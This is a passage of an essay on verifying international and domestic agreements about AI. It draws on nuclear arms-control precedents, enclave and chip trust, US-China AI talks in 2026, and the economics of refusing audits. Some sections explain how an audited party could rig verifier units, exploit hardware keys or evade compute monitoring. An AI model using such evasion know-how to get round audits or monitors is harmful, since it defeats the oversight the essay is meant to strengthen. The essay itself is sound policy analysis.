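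In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing a device to check whether a sealed container holds the material its owner has declared. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes, one made in each country from a joint design. A detector records the gamma rays coming from the container. Software checks whether their energies match the declared material and turns on a green or red light, and the device then deletes the measurements. The engineers used ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules, so inspectors could ask the host to swap a module and then examine the one it removed.

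The two countries tested the prototypes in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, with their roles reversed. The Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times during the dismantling and got a green light each time.

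Both teams reported high confidence, but the exercise had obvious weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The teams also became friendlier during the work. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), written by the two governments, later warned that people may mistake trust in the other side for confidence in the process.

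The engineers moved on to real plutonium in 2012, at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, and in 2014 they used more samples to estimate how often the device would be wrong. They also wrote its software in two languages, one close to machine code and one more readable, to learn which version was easier to authenticate. In 2015 the two governments still called the device a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

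The 2009 teams had only pretended to certify and authenticate their equipment. The green light showed only that the container held the declared type of material. Nothing in the exercise could prove that the material came from an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. A log of AI use has the same problem, because a fingerprint can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

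### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

An information barrier collects secret data and must then keep it from leaking. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that this makes the equipment complicated and therefore hard to certify and authenticate. Their alternative compares a test item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, without ever recording the secret data.

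1. The host secretly prepares sets of neutron detectors that already contain counts. The counts form the negative of the image a real warhead would produce, so they are high where a warhead would block most neutrons and low where it would let most of them through.
2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item.
3. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts.
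4. If the objects are identical, every detector ends with the same total, apart from random variation. The inspectors see a blank image, which tells them nothing about the design.

If the host has removed some material from the test item, more neutrons get through and the missing part shows up. The host could prepare a false set of detectors to hide the change, but it doesn't know which object the inspectors will put that set behind, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the deception. Five rounds have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5), though Glaser (2015) gives a slightly more cautious 95%. Glaser's simulation used a total of 5,000 counts per detector, where random variation is about 71 counts, or 1.4%. A very small change might therefore escape notice at one detector but would be harder to hide across many.

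*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) showed through calculations that its method could detect the removal of material while revealing nothing about the warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) described a laboratory test that confirmed two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The system's detectors contain no electronics, which removes one place to hide a bug. But the test used metal blocks, which are much simpler than warheads.

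Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out the main weakness to R&D World. To protect the design, the host has to prepare the detectors and carry out the measurement itself, so the inspectors control too little of the process to have much reason to trust it. The random choice in step 2 answers part of this objection, but the inspectors still need to know that the detectors work and that the reference warhead is real. In his Beijing talk *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, Marleau (2015) stressed that the whole system needs certification and authentication, not just the hardware.

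No treaty has used either method. The simplest reason is that nuclear agreements have limited missiles, launchers and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads, so no treaty has required it. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to verify weapons material in secret forms, but no inspections followed. The missing technology may have been one reason governments avoided limits on warheads. But even an excellent instrument doesn't make governments want an agreement, and the same is probably true of AI verifiers.

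Among AI verifiers, a secure enclave is like an information barrier, because it reads the secret records and releases only a verdict. A zero-knowledge proof is closer to the neutron method, because the checking party never needs a device that can read the records. Marleau's objection also applies, because the audited party produces the proof itself, and the proof covers only the records that party committed to.

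### Joint design, open code and neutral ground

Usually one side builds the equipment and the other tries to confirm that it is safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, designs and authenticates its own instruments before the host certifies them. MacArthur and colleagues prefer joint design, in which each side keeps an identical reference copy and neither may add a component or procedure that the other doesn't fully understand. The device should do as little as possible, hold no secrets when switched off, and come with documents complete enough for an outsider to build another.

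Joint design is slow and works only if both sides want it to. MacArthur and colleagues assume they do. A government that accepted an audit only for show could keep finding faults in each new draft, and its partner would struggle to tell this from honest caution.

Publishing the design and code lets outsiders look for faults. Harack and colleagues suggest cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw, and think public testing could be tougher than any great power could manage alone. This would help smaller countries and legislatures most, since they have few experts of their own. However, an intelligence service that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it for later use, and no plausible prize would change that. The published code also has to match the software that actually runs, and Huawei's laboratory in Britain struggled for years to show such a match.

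A neutral site stops either side from working on the machine alone. The audited party's own building is more convenient, and the records never have to leave the country, but the party's staff have all year to look for a way to break into the machine. At a neutral site, the audited party has to trust encryption and shared guards to protect its records abroad. The country that provides the site could also come under pressure from a stronger one. The scheme of Harack and colleagues is a reasonable compromise, since only the machine that tests the records is at a neutral site.

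### Ten units, five dismantled

Random selection solves the problem of who examines the equipment last. In the procedure MacArthur and colleagues propose, the host certifies several identical units. The inspectors then pick one to use and others to take home and dismantle. The host has checked every unit, so it doesn't mind which one they use. The inspectors never examine the unit they use, but the host couldn't know in advance which one they would pick.

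Suppose the host supplies ten units and the inspectors dismantle five at random. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspectors find it half the time. If it has rigged three, the inspectors miss all of them only when all three are among the five left intact. The chance of this is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or about 8%, so the inspectors find at least one 92% of the time. The last column assumes that they then use one of the remaining five, also picked at random.

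| Rigged units out of ten | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of using a rigged unit and finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A 50% chance of finding a single rigged unit can be enough to deter the host, because the host gains nothing unless the inspectors use that unit. Its best plan is to rig just one of the ten, which has a one in ten chance of succeeding and a five in ten chance of being discovered. If it tried this at every inspection with a new set of ten, it would have about one chance in six of succeeding before the inspectors caught it. Few governments would accept those odds if discovery ended a treaty they valued.

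The figures hold only if the inspectors' laboratory recognises every rigged unit it takes apart. If it misses half of them, the chance of finding a single one falls to 25%. Both sides must also guard the units from selection until use, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practical side of random selection is "not well understood".

The checking party could instead supply the units and let the host dismantle five. This is usually worse, because a 10% chance of using a bugged unit is much harder to accept than a 10% chance of using one that hides a violation. The host can't undo a leak of its secrets, whereas a later inspection may still uncover a hidden violation.

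Using several independent verifiers creates a similar conflict. Suppose the audited party passes only if three verifiers agree, and each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets cheating go undetected. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three have one is 0.1%. But if each also has a 10% chance of leaking secrets, the chance that at least one leaks is 27%. Adding verifiers therefore lowers the checking party's risk but raises the host's, unless the host can watch everything that leaves the room. If each verifier wrongly flags 1% of honest audits, false alarms also rise to about 3%. Rival states may do best with two verifiers, one trusted by each side.

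### Whose chips, and whose keys

These methods work best on simple devices, and AI chips are among the most complicated objects anyone makes. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to check the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either, so inspectors who dismantle one learn little about the others. Joint manufacture would avoid this problem, but companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would have to reveal their most valuable trade secrets.

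The number of devices also matters. Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 recording devices, and the host supplies 1,100 so that inspectors can dismantle 100 chosen at random. If only one device were rigged, they would find it just 9% of the time. To reach 50%, they would have to dismantle as many devices as the data centre used. If the host had to rig 30 devices to hide a large project, inspectors dismantling 100 would find at least one about 94% of the time. Inspecting a random sample can therefore reveal large-scale cheating at a big data centre, but to catch a few improper searches, it is safer to send all the traffic through a handful of devices and examine those closely.

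A secure enclave's attestation is only as trustworthy as the secret key in its chip, and nearly all the enclaves in wide use come from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which are all American companies. If the US government could compel one of them to misuse its keys, China would have reason to worry that chips in Chinese data centres might leak secrets to the United States and that chips in American data centres might sign false reports. Researchers have also defeated current enclaves when they had physical access to the machines, as a data centre's owner does.

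China has already raised the first of these worries in public. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence. China was also promoting its own chip makers, so it had a commercial reason to cast doubt on Nvidia.

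The American calls for tracking features that the regulator had pointed to were real. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include location verification, to make smuggling harder. The White House recommended exploring location checks in its July 2025 AI plan. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that could help locate chips, but made it optional for customers. By then, according to press reports, Chinese officials had told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Using domestic chips eases China's fear of leaks, but Washington would then have to trust attestations signed by Chinese hardware.

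The purpose of a location check is to enforce American export controls, though the feature is modest and doesn't read anyone's data. If the same part of the chip also signed audit results, Beijing could reasonably see the audit as another American control. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use for enforcement. A negotiator would do better still to keep auditing and enforcement on separate hardware.

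One way to avoid relying on the AI chip and its maker is to use external devices. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept the data passing between chips so that both can compare it with the declared work. These devices can be simpler than the chips they monitor, and their makers can design them for security instead of speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building new metering features into the chips themselves would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough data centres had them.

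Ansari also argues that designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because no hardware can be made secure against a determined state. This standard makes sense when the audited party wants to appear compliant, since evidence of tampering would embarrass it. It offers less protection against a government that no longer cares about appearances.

Zero-knowledge proofs that take less computing power also reduce the need for trusted chips. The checking party can verify a proof on its own computer, without relying on a key from a factory. Some device still has to make the fingerprints when the system writes each record, but this is far simpler than running a model, so both sides have a better chance of building a device they can fully inspect.

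In a domestic audit, a ministry and a legislature may both accept the same foreign chip, but they are more likely to disagree about who certifies it. Governments usually ask a national cybersecurity agency to approve sensitive equipment, and in some countries that agency belongs to an intelligence service whose own AI use the audit should cover. The legislature should therefore be able to hire its own laboratory and choose which units to send there.

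### Who writes the test

Even if both sides trust the machine, whoever writes the code it runs has a lot of control over the answer. Suppose the interior ministry needs a senior judge's approval before it uses AI to search political opponents' messages. The code that checks this needs a list of opponents. If the ministry keeps the list, it can leave out journalists and local candidates, but if the opposition keeps it, a party could add a donor whom the police are investigating for fraud. An election commission could instead supply the names of candidates and party officers. This list would miss some people who deserve protection, but neither side could easily manipulate it.

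Whoever chooses the questions can also use them to spy. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one record in a million. The British and Norwegian teams noticed a similar danger in their exercise, where facts that were harmless individually could become sensitive together. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them. An AI agreement could likewise fix the full list of questions and how often the checking party may ask each one.

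Because a fixed list makes it easier for the audited party to prepare, Harack and colleagues would let the checking party keep some test content secret. An arms-control engineer would see this as a black box that neither side should accept. The checking party could give the host a fingerprint of the hidden content before the audit and reveal the content afterwards. The host would then discover any improper question, but only after the machine had answered it.

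The code will also need updates, because programmers make mistakes and AI systems change. Letting one side update it alone would leave the original agreement meaning little, but if both must approve every change, either can block a repair it dislikes. The agreement should state what happens when they disagree. If audits stop during a disagreement, an audited party with something to hide will never approve an update. A better rule would keep the old version running unless somebody shows that it leaks secrets. In that case, the host could pause the tests for a few weeks. The hardware would keep making fingerprints during the pause, so the repaired code could check that period later.

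Somebody also has to rule on unclear results. Even a red light on the British and Norwegian device could mean either that the material was absent or that there was too little of it. Daley notes that a zero-knowledge protocol can't decide whom to trust with such a ruling. A joint committee is fair but can deadlock, as the missile treaty's commission did. The audited party benefits from keeping messy records if an unresolved result counts as a pass, and the checking party benefits from a vague test if it counts as a violation. The parties could instead publish the number of unresolved entries and check a larger sample if that number is high. If they still disagreed, a panel whose members both sides had approved in advance could examine the disputed entries.

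The audited party should be able to check the process too. Daley recommends giving it evidence of what the system collected, kept and disclosed, so it doesn't have to trust the inspectors to ignore what they weren't supposed to see.

### Building the instruments before the treaty

Governments can start on much of this work before they agree on any limits. Seismologists from rival blocs spent two decades preparing a system to monitor a full ban on nuclear tests before governments concluded the treaty. Console (2025), who took part, traces the idea in *The GSE Story* to two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, they decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that a permanent group needed a clear mandate from governments.

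The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. American experts attended the first session, Soviet experts had joined by August 1977, and Chinese experts had joined by 1986. A later report by the group also lists specialists from India, Pakistan and Iran. The group's task was to specify a network of seismic stations, a way to exchange the data and centres to analyse it. It was not asked to decide whether governments should ban tests or whether a particular country had cheated.

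The group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984 the stations mostly sent short summaries of tremors over the weather services' network. The 1991 trial added full recordings, which Console puts at 3.1 megabytes a day. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from these two trials. The third trial began in 1995 and developed a prototype of a single international centre. Governments then built the group's ideas into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

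The experts could work together during the Cold War partly because they practised mainly on natural earthquakes, which are not secret. The centres in Moscow and Arlington also meant that neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. Under the later treaty, the international centre supplies data and the member states decide what it means. This made the centre easier to accept, but the hardest disputes still have to be settled politically. The treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries haven't ratified it.

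AI engineers could do something similar with invented logs. Teams from each country could run an openly available model, fill its records with made-up searches and hide known violations among them. Each team would then test the proposed verifier and count the violations it missed, false alarms it raised and secrets it leaked. These trials would be much easier to run than realistic nuclear ones, which need kilograms of plutonium in a building the host controls. An AI team can make a million test records in an afternoon and share them with everyone.

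Daley calls the seismologists an imperfect model, partly because they worked within existing arms-control institutions. Trials with invented logs could run every few months, and companies or universities could start them without a mandate. Daley also recommends that the teams agree beforehand which attacks to simulate, disclose who pays them and let independent groups repeat the tests. It would help to have engineers from each country's security services try to break the other side's equipment. If they try hard and fail, their own governments are more likely to believe the equipment is safe.

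## Whether the United States and China would check each other's AI

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has agreed to let the other check its AI.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the planned AI talks one of the most important results of the May summit in Beijing. When President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September, each government published a few sentences about the talks, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a communication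 channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version is almost the same but uses the term "AI". AI is seventh of the eight results in the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Neither version provides for verification, so nobody has to produce records, admit inspectors or accept tests. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet doesn't even define "incident". Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press for Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) still valued the regular contact between officials, which could stop a problem from escalating.

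Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would probably object to a permanent international inspection agency, but his statement doesn't rule out checks between two countries. American negotiators may find a narrow bilateral arrangement easier to defend at home.

The incident channel could be a starting point for checking each other's AI. Suppose AI agents in a Chinese data centre break into an American hospital's network, and Beijing says that no official ordered the attack. Washington would have little reason to believe this. But if the data centre's operator had been sending fingerprints of its logs to an outside body all along, Beijing could disclose the relevant entries and show who had instructed the agents. An innocent government would have a strong motive to do so, because it would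 want to avoid retaliation and would need to disclose only a few hours of one operator's records. The records would not cover undeclared machines, so they would help most when other evidence already linked the attack to a particular data centre.

### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together on AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the wider meeting of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

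The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much weaker rule because it leaves minor actions to the machine. Xinhua's account mentions neither rule. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

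An earlier understanding had a firmer basis because both governments included it in their written accounts. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on this with talks about other military uses of AI. But the 2024 understanding has no means of verification either.

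Bessent's version would also be hard to check. Code could confirm that an officer signed an approval before each strike, but not that the officer had thought about it. If an AI system proposes 300 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, a human has been involved every time but has spent an average of 12 seconds on each target. A useful rule would have to define a major action and perhaps set a minimum review time, and neither government has published anything that specific. The promise is also weak evidence that either government would accept an audit, because most commanders want to stay in charge of their own weapons anyway.

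### Chinese and Western researchers on verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, published a joint paper by twelve researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) uses lessons from past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

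The tools described so far fit roughly into these groups. METR's staff at Anthropic provide oversight, because they examine evidence and form a judgment. FlashProve supplies proofs about individual computations. Monitoring devices on the cables between chips belong to the infrastructure. The approaches can make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a proof can't reveal an undeclared data centre, but an inspector or an inventory of chips might. Between rivals, human oversight is available soonest but probably also carries the greatest risk of spying. Shih and colleagues add that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that a workable arrangement will need more research and the involvement of governments and industry.

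The two countries have some experience of inspection. Apart from the agreement on audit papers, the closest precedent is probably a 2004 understanding that lets American officials visit Chinese companies to check how they use certain American exports. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits, and for long periods few took place. In October 2022 Washington announced that it would put companies on a stricter trade blacklist if their government kept blocking the checks. More visits followed, and in August 2023 the United States removed 27 Chinese organisations from its list of buyers it couldn't verify. The visits show that Beijing doesn't always refuse to let foreign officials check how technology is used in China. But China accepted them under a trade threat, the inspectors were looking at companies, and Chinese officials got no right to inspect American ones.

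The United States and China found it easier to cooperate on monitoring when neither was the target. During the 1980s, their intelligence services jointly ran listening posts in Xinjiang to follow Soviet missile tests. Talks about their own weapons have been more fragile. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, and an AI dialogue could end the same way.

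Technical research may be less exposed to such disputes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of research by whether joint work could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds verification methods among the more suitable areas. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two governments begin by sharing information about emerging threats and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities. Sharing a test method concedes much less than letting a rival run the test, but it would give both sides' engineers practice in deciding what they can safely disclose.

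### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley gives the most developed argument that such checks could undermine themselves. His example is an agreement to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A joint technical body would compare the declarations with records from the chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. In Daley's account, the difficulties then feed on one another:

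1. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, the monitors may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and which sites do secret work.
2. The host fears spying and restricts the data.
3. With less data, the monitors can't be sure whether a busy cluster is serving customers or training a forbidden model.
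4. Opponents of the agreement at home cite this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
5. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

AI speeds up the cycle. A rival could use it to combine a harmless-looking report of chip failures with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and scientific publications, and so estimate how reliable a country's computing is and when its next model will be ready. Better analysis helps the monitors detect violations, but it also gives the host more reason to withhold data. In the bargaining illustration, raising the chance of detection from 40% to 75% would be enough for a deal if the leak stayed at s = 1, but not if the same improvement raised the leak to s = 3.

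The fourth step could be especially hard to overcome in Washington. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. Opponents in China have no comparable vote, though the country's security services can raise the same doubts in private.

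Daley doesn't estimate how strong each step is, and the cycle needn't continue forever. American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect anywhere for missiles once they considered having Soviet inspectors in American factories. An AI agreement that gave both countries equal inspection rights could have a similar effect, because Chinese inspectors would alarm American developers. This won't persuade opponents who want no agreement, but it gives officials who do want one a reason to settle for less access.

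### Limiting what the monitoring reveals

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else. The technical body would specify in advance what each channel could reveal, test how much leaked when somebody asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone could keep the data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He sees it as a demonstration of the method, but cautions that it doesn't show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

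One way to measure the most information that could leak is to count the yes-or-no answers, since each reveals at most one bit. For example, if a country has 50 large clusters and reports whether any of them exceeded the limit, that single answer reveals at most one bit.

| What the host reports | Answers a year | Most the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each cluster, every week | 2,600 | 2,600 bits |
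| The whole country, every week | 52 | 52 bits |
| The whole country, every quarter | 4 | 4 bits |

A single weekly answer for the whole country would hide what each cluster was doing and still give fairly quick warning. A quarterly answer would reveal even less, but a developer could finish a three-month training run before anyone heard about it. The number of bits revealed also doesn't measure how valuable each one is. The answer that reveals the start of an enormous run may matter more to a rival than all the others, although that is the one fact the agreement is meant to disclose.

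Daley concedes that filtering can't control what intelligence services learn from other sources. He therefore wants independent tests of the remaining doubts, so that opponents can't raise each one as a new discovery whenever agreement is near. A panel with security clearances could examine the sensitive cases and publish its conclusions with a margin of error. Both governments would have to trust the panel, which may be as hard to achieve as trust in the equipment.

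Monitors also need to discover a forbidden run before the developer has finished and copied the model, because they can do little about it afterward. Daley proposes that hardware report during training, that challenges be handled quickly, and that penalties escalate from extra inspections to a suspension of market access. However, faster reporting means more frequent reports, which leak more information.

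### Why large training runs are easier to check

The main reason for optimism is the amount of hardware that a large training run needs. A run of 10^27 arithmetic operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 a second, would take about 29 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need roughly 320,000 chips and, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, about 450 megawatts of electricity, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. Satellites can detect the construction of a site like that, and its suppliers and electricity company will know about it.

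If the work were split among ten sites, each would still need 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. With a hundred sites, each would need only 4.5 megawatts and could look like an ordinary data centre, but the sites would be difficult to connect and many more people would know about the project. An inventory of chips could still reveal that thousands were missing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that governments needn't wait for perfect cryptography, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace it. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely on people, such as whistleblowers, instead of devices. Anyone cheating would have to evade several methods at once. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of detecting a secret project, the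 chance that at least one would detect it would be 78% (1 − 0.6^3).

This doesn't fully answer Daley, because hosts fear physical access most. If inspectors walk through a data centre because its chips can't yet produce a trustworthy report, they will see much more than the report would have shown. Substituting inspections for chip reports therefore works best at sites built for commercial training and kept apart from military work.

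Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a training run at one-ninth of the limit could produce a model as capable as one trained at the limit today. Daley points out that models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by spending longer on each answer. An agreement would need a way to lower the limit, and each reduction would bring more sites under monitoring.

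### What the leader and the follower stand to gain

Both countries could benefit from knowing about each other's large training runs. Otherwise, either might mistake ordinary construction for a sudden attempt to win the race and respond with an expensive emergency programme. But the country that is behind would benefit more from this warning, because the leader has more to gain from surprise.

Whether the leader should accept checks depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to win by surprise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the leader values a lasting monopoly at 100 and believes it has a chance p of getting one by surprise. Giving warning would halve that chance, an expected loss of 50p. Suppose warning also cuts the chance of an emergency arms race from 40% to 10%, and the leader would lose 20 in such a race. That is an expected gain of 6, so the leader should accept if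 p is below 12% and refuse if it is higher. The follower has little hope of winning by surprise, so it gives up much less for a similar gain.

The American government talks like a leader with a high p. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. He also insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. That may be true of a promise nobody checks, but a monitoring agreement would be harder to keep separate from the competition because it would disclose competitively important information.

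Monitoring could give China the warning that a follower wants, but it would also reveal how few advanced chips China has and where it gets them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. If a Chinese developer declared a training run on rented chips, American officials would learn which data centre to cut off. Khrushchev had a similar reason to keep inspectors from seeing how weak his arsenal was.

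Xi said in September that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Chinese officials could use that principle to reject inspections as a sign of distrust, or to ask for looser export controls in return for accepting them. If American negotiators want China to declare its chips, they will probably have to promise not to use the declarations to enforce export controls. That promise may not be enough, because American officials can't easily forget what they learn from the declarations. The United States might have to offer something more tangible, such as licences for a fixed number of chips at monitored sites.

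These incentives could change quickly. If the gap narrows, the United States would risk less by giving warning and have more reason to fear a surprise from China. A serious accident could also persuade both governments that an open race is more dangerous than they thought. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a private agreement between the two leaders seems more likely there than a multilateral one.

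### Checking training and checking use

Most proposals for a US–China agreement would check training and computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for instance, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would cap the scale of training and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. Monitors would look for clusters training forbidden models, and wouldn't need to know who was giving orders to permitted models.

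An agreement designed to find 320,000 chips would not detect the far smaller amount of computing needed to monitor hundreds of political opponents. Suppose a security service wants an AI system to read the messages of 500 opponents, who each send 200 messages a day of about 100 tokens. That is 10 million tokens a day, or about 116 a second, which a single modern AI server can handle.

Checking how AI is used would also require the two governments to open the records they guard most closely. A count of arithmetic operations can show that a cluster stayed below a limit without revealing what it was computing. But to show that nobody used the cluster to plan an attack, a person or a program has to examine the instructions it was given. Although the Shenzhen understanding sounds like the easier promise, it concerns this kind of use and so would need the more intrusive check.

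The two governments also have little reason to ask for checks on each other's domestic abuse of AI. Each wants to know whether the other's AI could attack its networks or start a war, but gains little security from learning whether the other government spies illegally on its own opposition. China would almost certainly call such a demand interference in its internal affairs, and an American administration would be very unlikely to accept Chinese monitoring of its police. A US–China agreement could therefore work well and still do nothing to stop a leader in either country from using AI against political opponents.

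The agreement could still make domestic audits easier. It would produce a register of large data centres, along with some monitoring devices that experts from both countries had tried to break. A legislature could ask for versions of these devices on its own government's systems and give the records to a domestic overseer. In the United States, Congress would have to demand this separately, because the audit would examine orders from the president who negotiated the agreement, among others. The Communist Party controls China's legislature, so a Chinese domestic audit would have no independent auditor unless the Party created one.

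## Judging a refusal or a partial yes

Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to let the other check its AI, and the leading developers have accepted tests of their models but not audits of how people use them. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* treats refusing a check as a confession of having something to hide if the check demonstrably reveals nothing that the institution may legitimately keep secret.

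The essay applies the rule to a cloud company that claims not to train AI on its customers' data, and to a government that claims its surveillance system targets only people named in warrants. In both cases, a machine could read the secret records and reveal only whether the claim is true. That leaves the question of what honest reason either would have to refuse. Economists have studied nearly the same question since the 1980s, and their answer depends on what the check costs and who is watching.

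### When silence is bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately, considered a seller who knows the quality of its goods and can prove it but doesn't have to. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so any seller above 0.5 would gain by proving its quality. Once those sellers do, the silent ones average 0.25, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 have a reason to prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst sellers stay silent, and buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's goods are of the lowest quality.

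The essay's rule replaces quality with how well a party follows the rules on using AI. By that rule, every party except the one that follows them worst would accept a free audit.

But audits aren't free. The cost c includes leaked secrets, the risk of a false alarm and the engineers' time. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 worked out what a cost does to the argument. Suppose everyone below some level t stays silent. Observers then rate a silent party at the average of that group, t/2. A party exactly at t gets the same from disclosing as from staying silent, so

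t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

Every party below 2c stays silent. The table's last column shows the probability that a silent party is in the worst tenth of all parties.

| Cost c | Share that stays silent | Average quality of the silent | Chance that a silent party is in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 10% |

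At c = 0.3, a party with a quality of 0.55 is better than most but still stays silent, because observers rate a silent party at 0.3 and proving its quality would leave it with 0.25 after the cost. At c = 0.5 nobody discloses, so a refusal carries no information. Reading a refusal as a confession is therefore about right when the cost is very low, but badly wrong when it is high.

This is a good argument for building better verifiers even while nobody accepts them. If cryptography lowers c from 0.3 to 0.1, two-thirds of the parties that used to stay silent will come forward, and observers can reasonably think worse of the rest.

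### An audience that can punish silence

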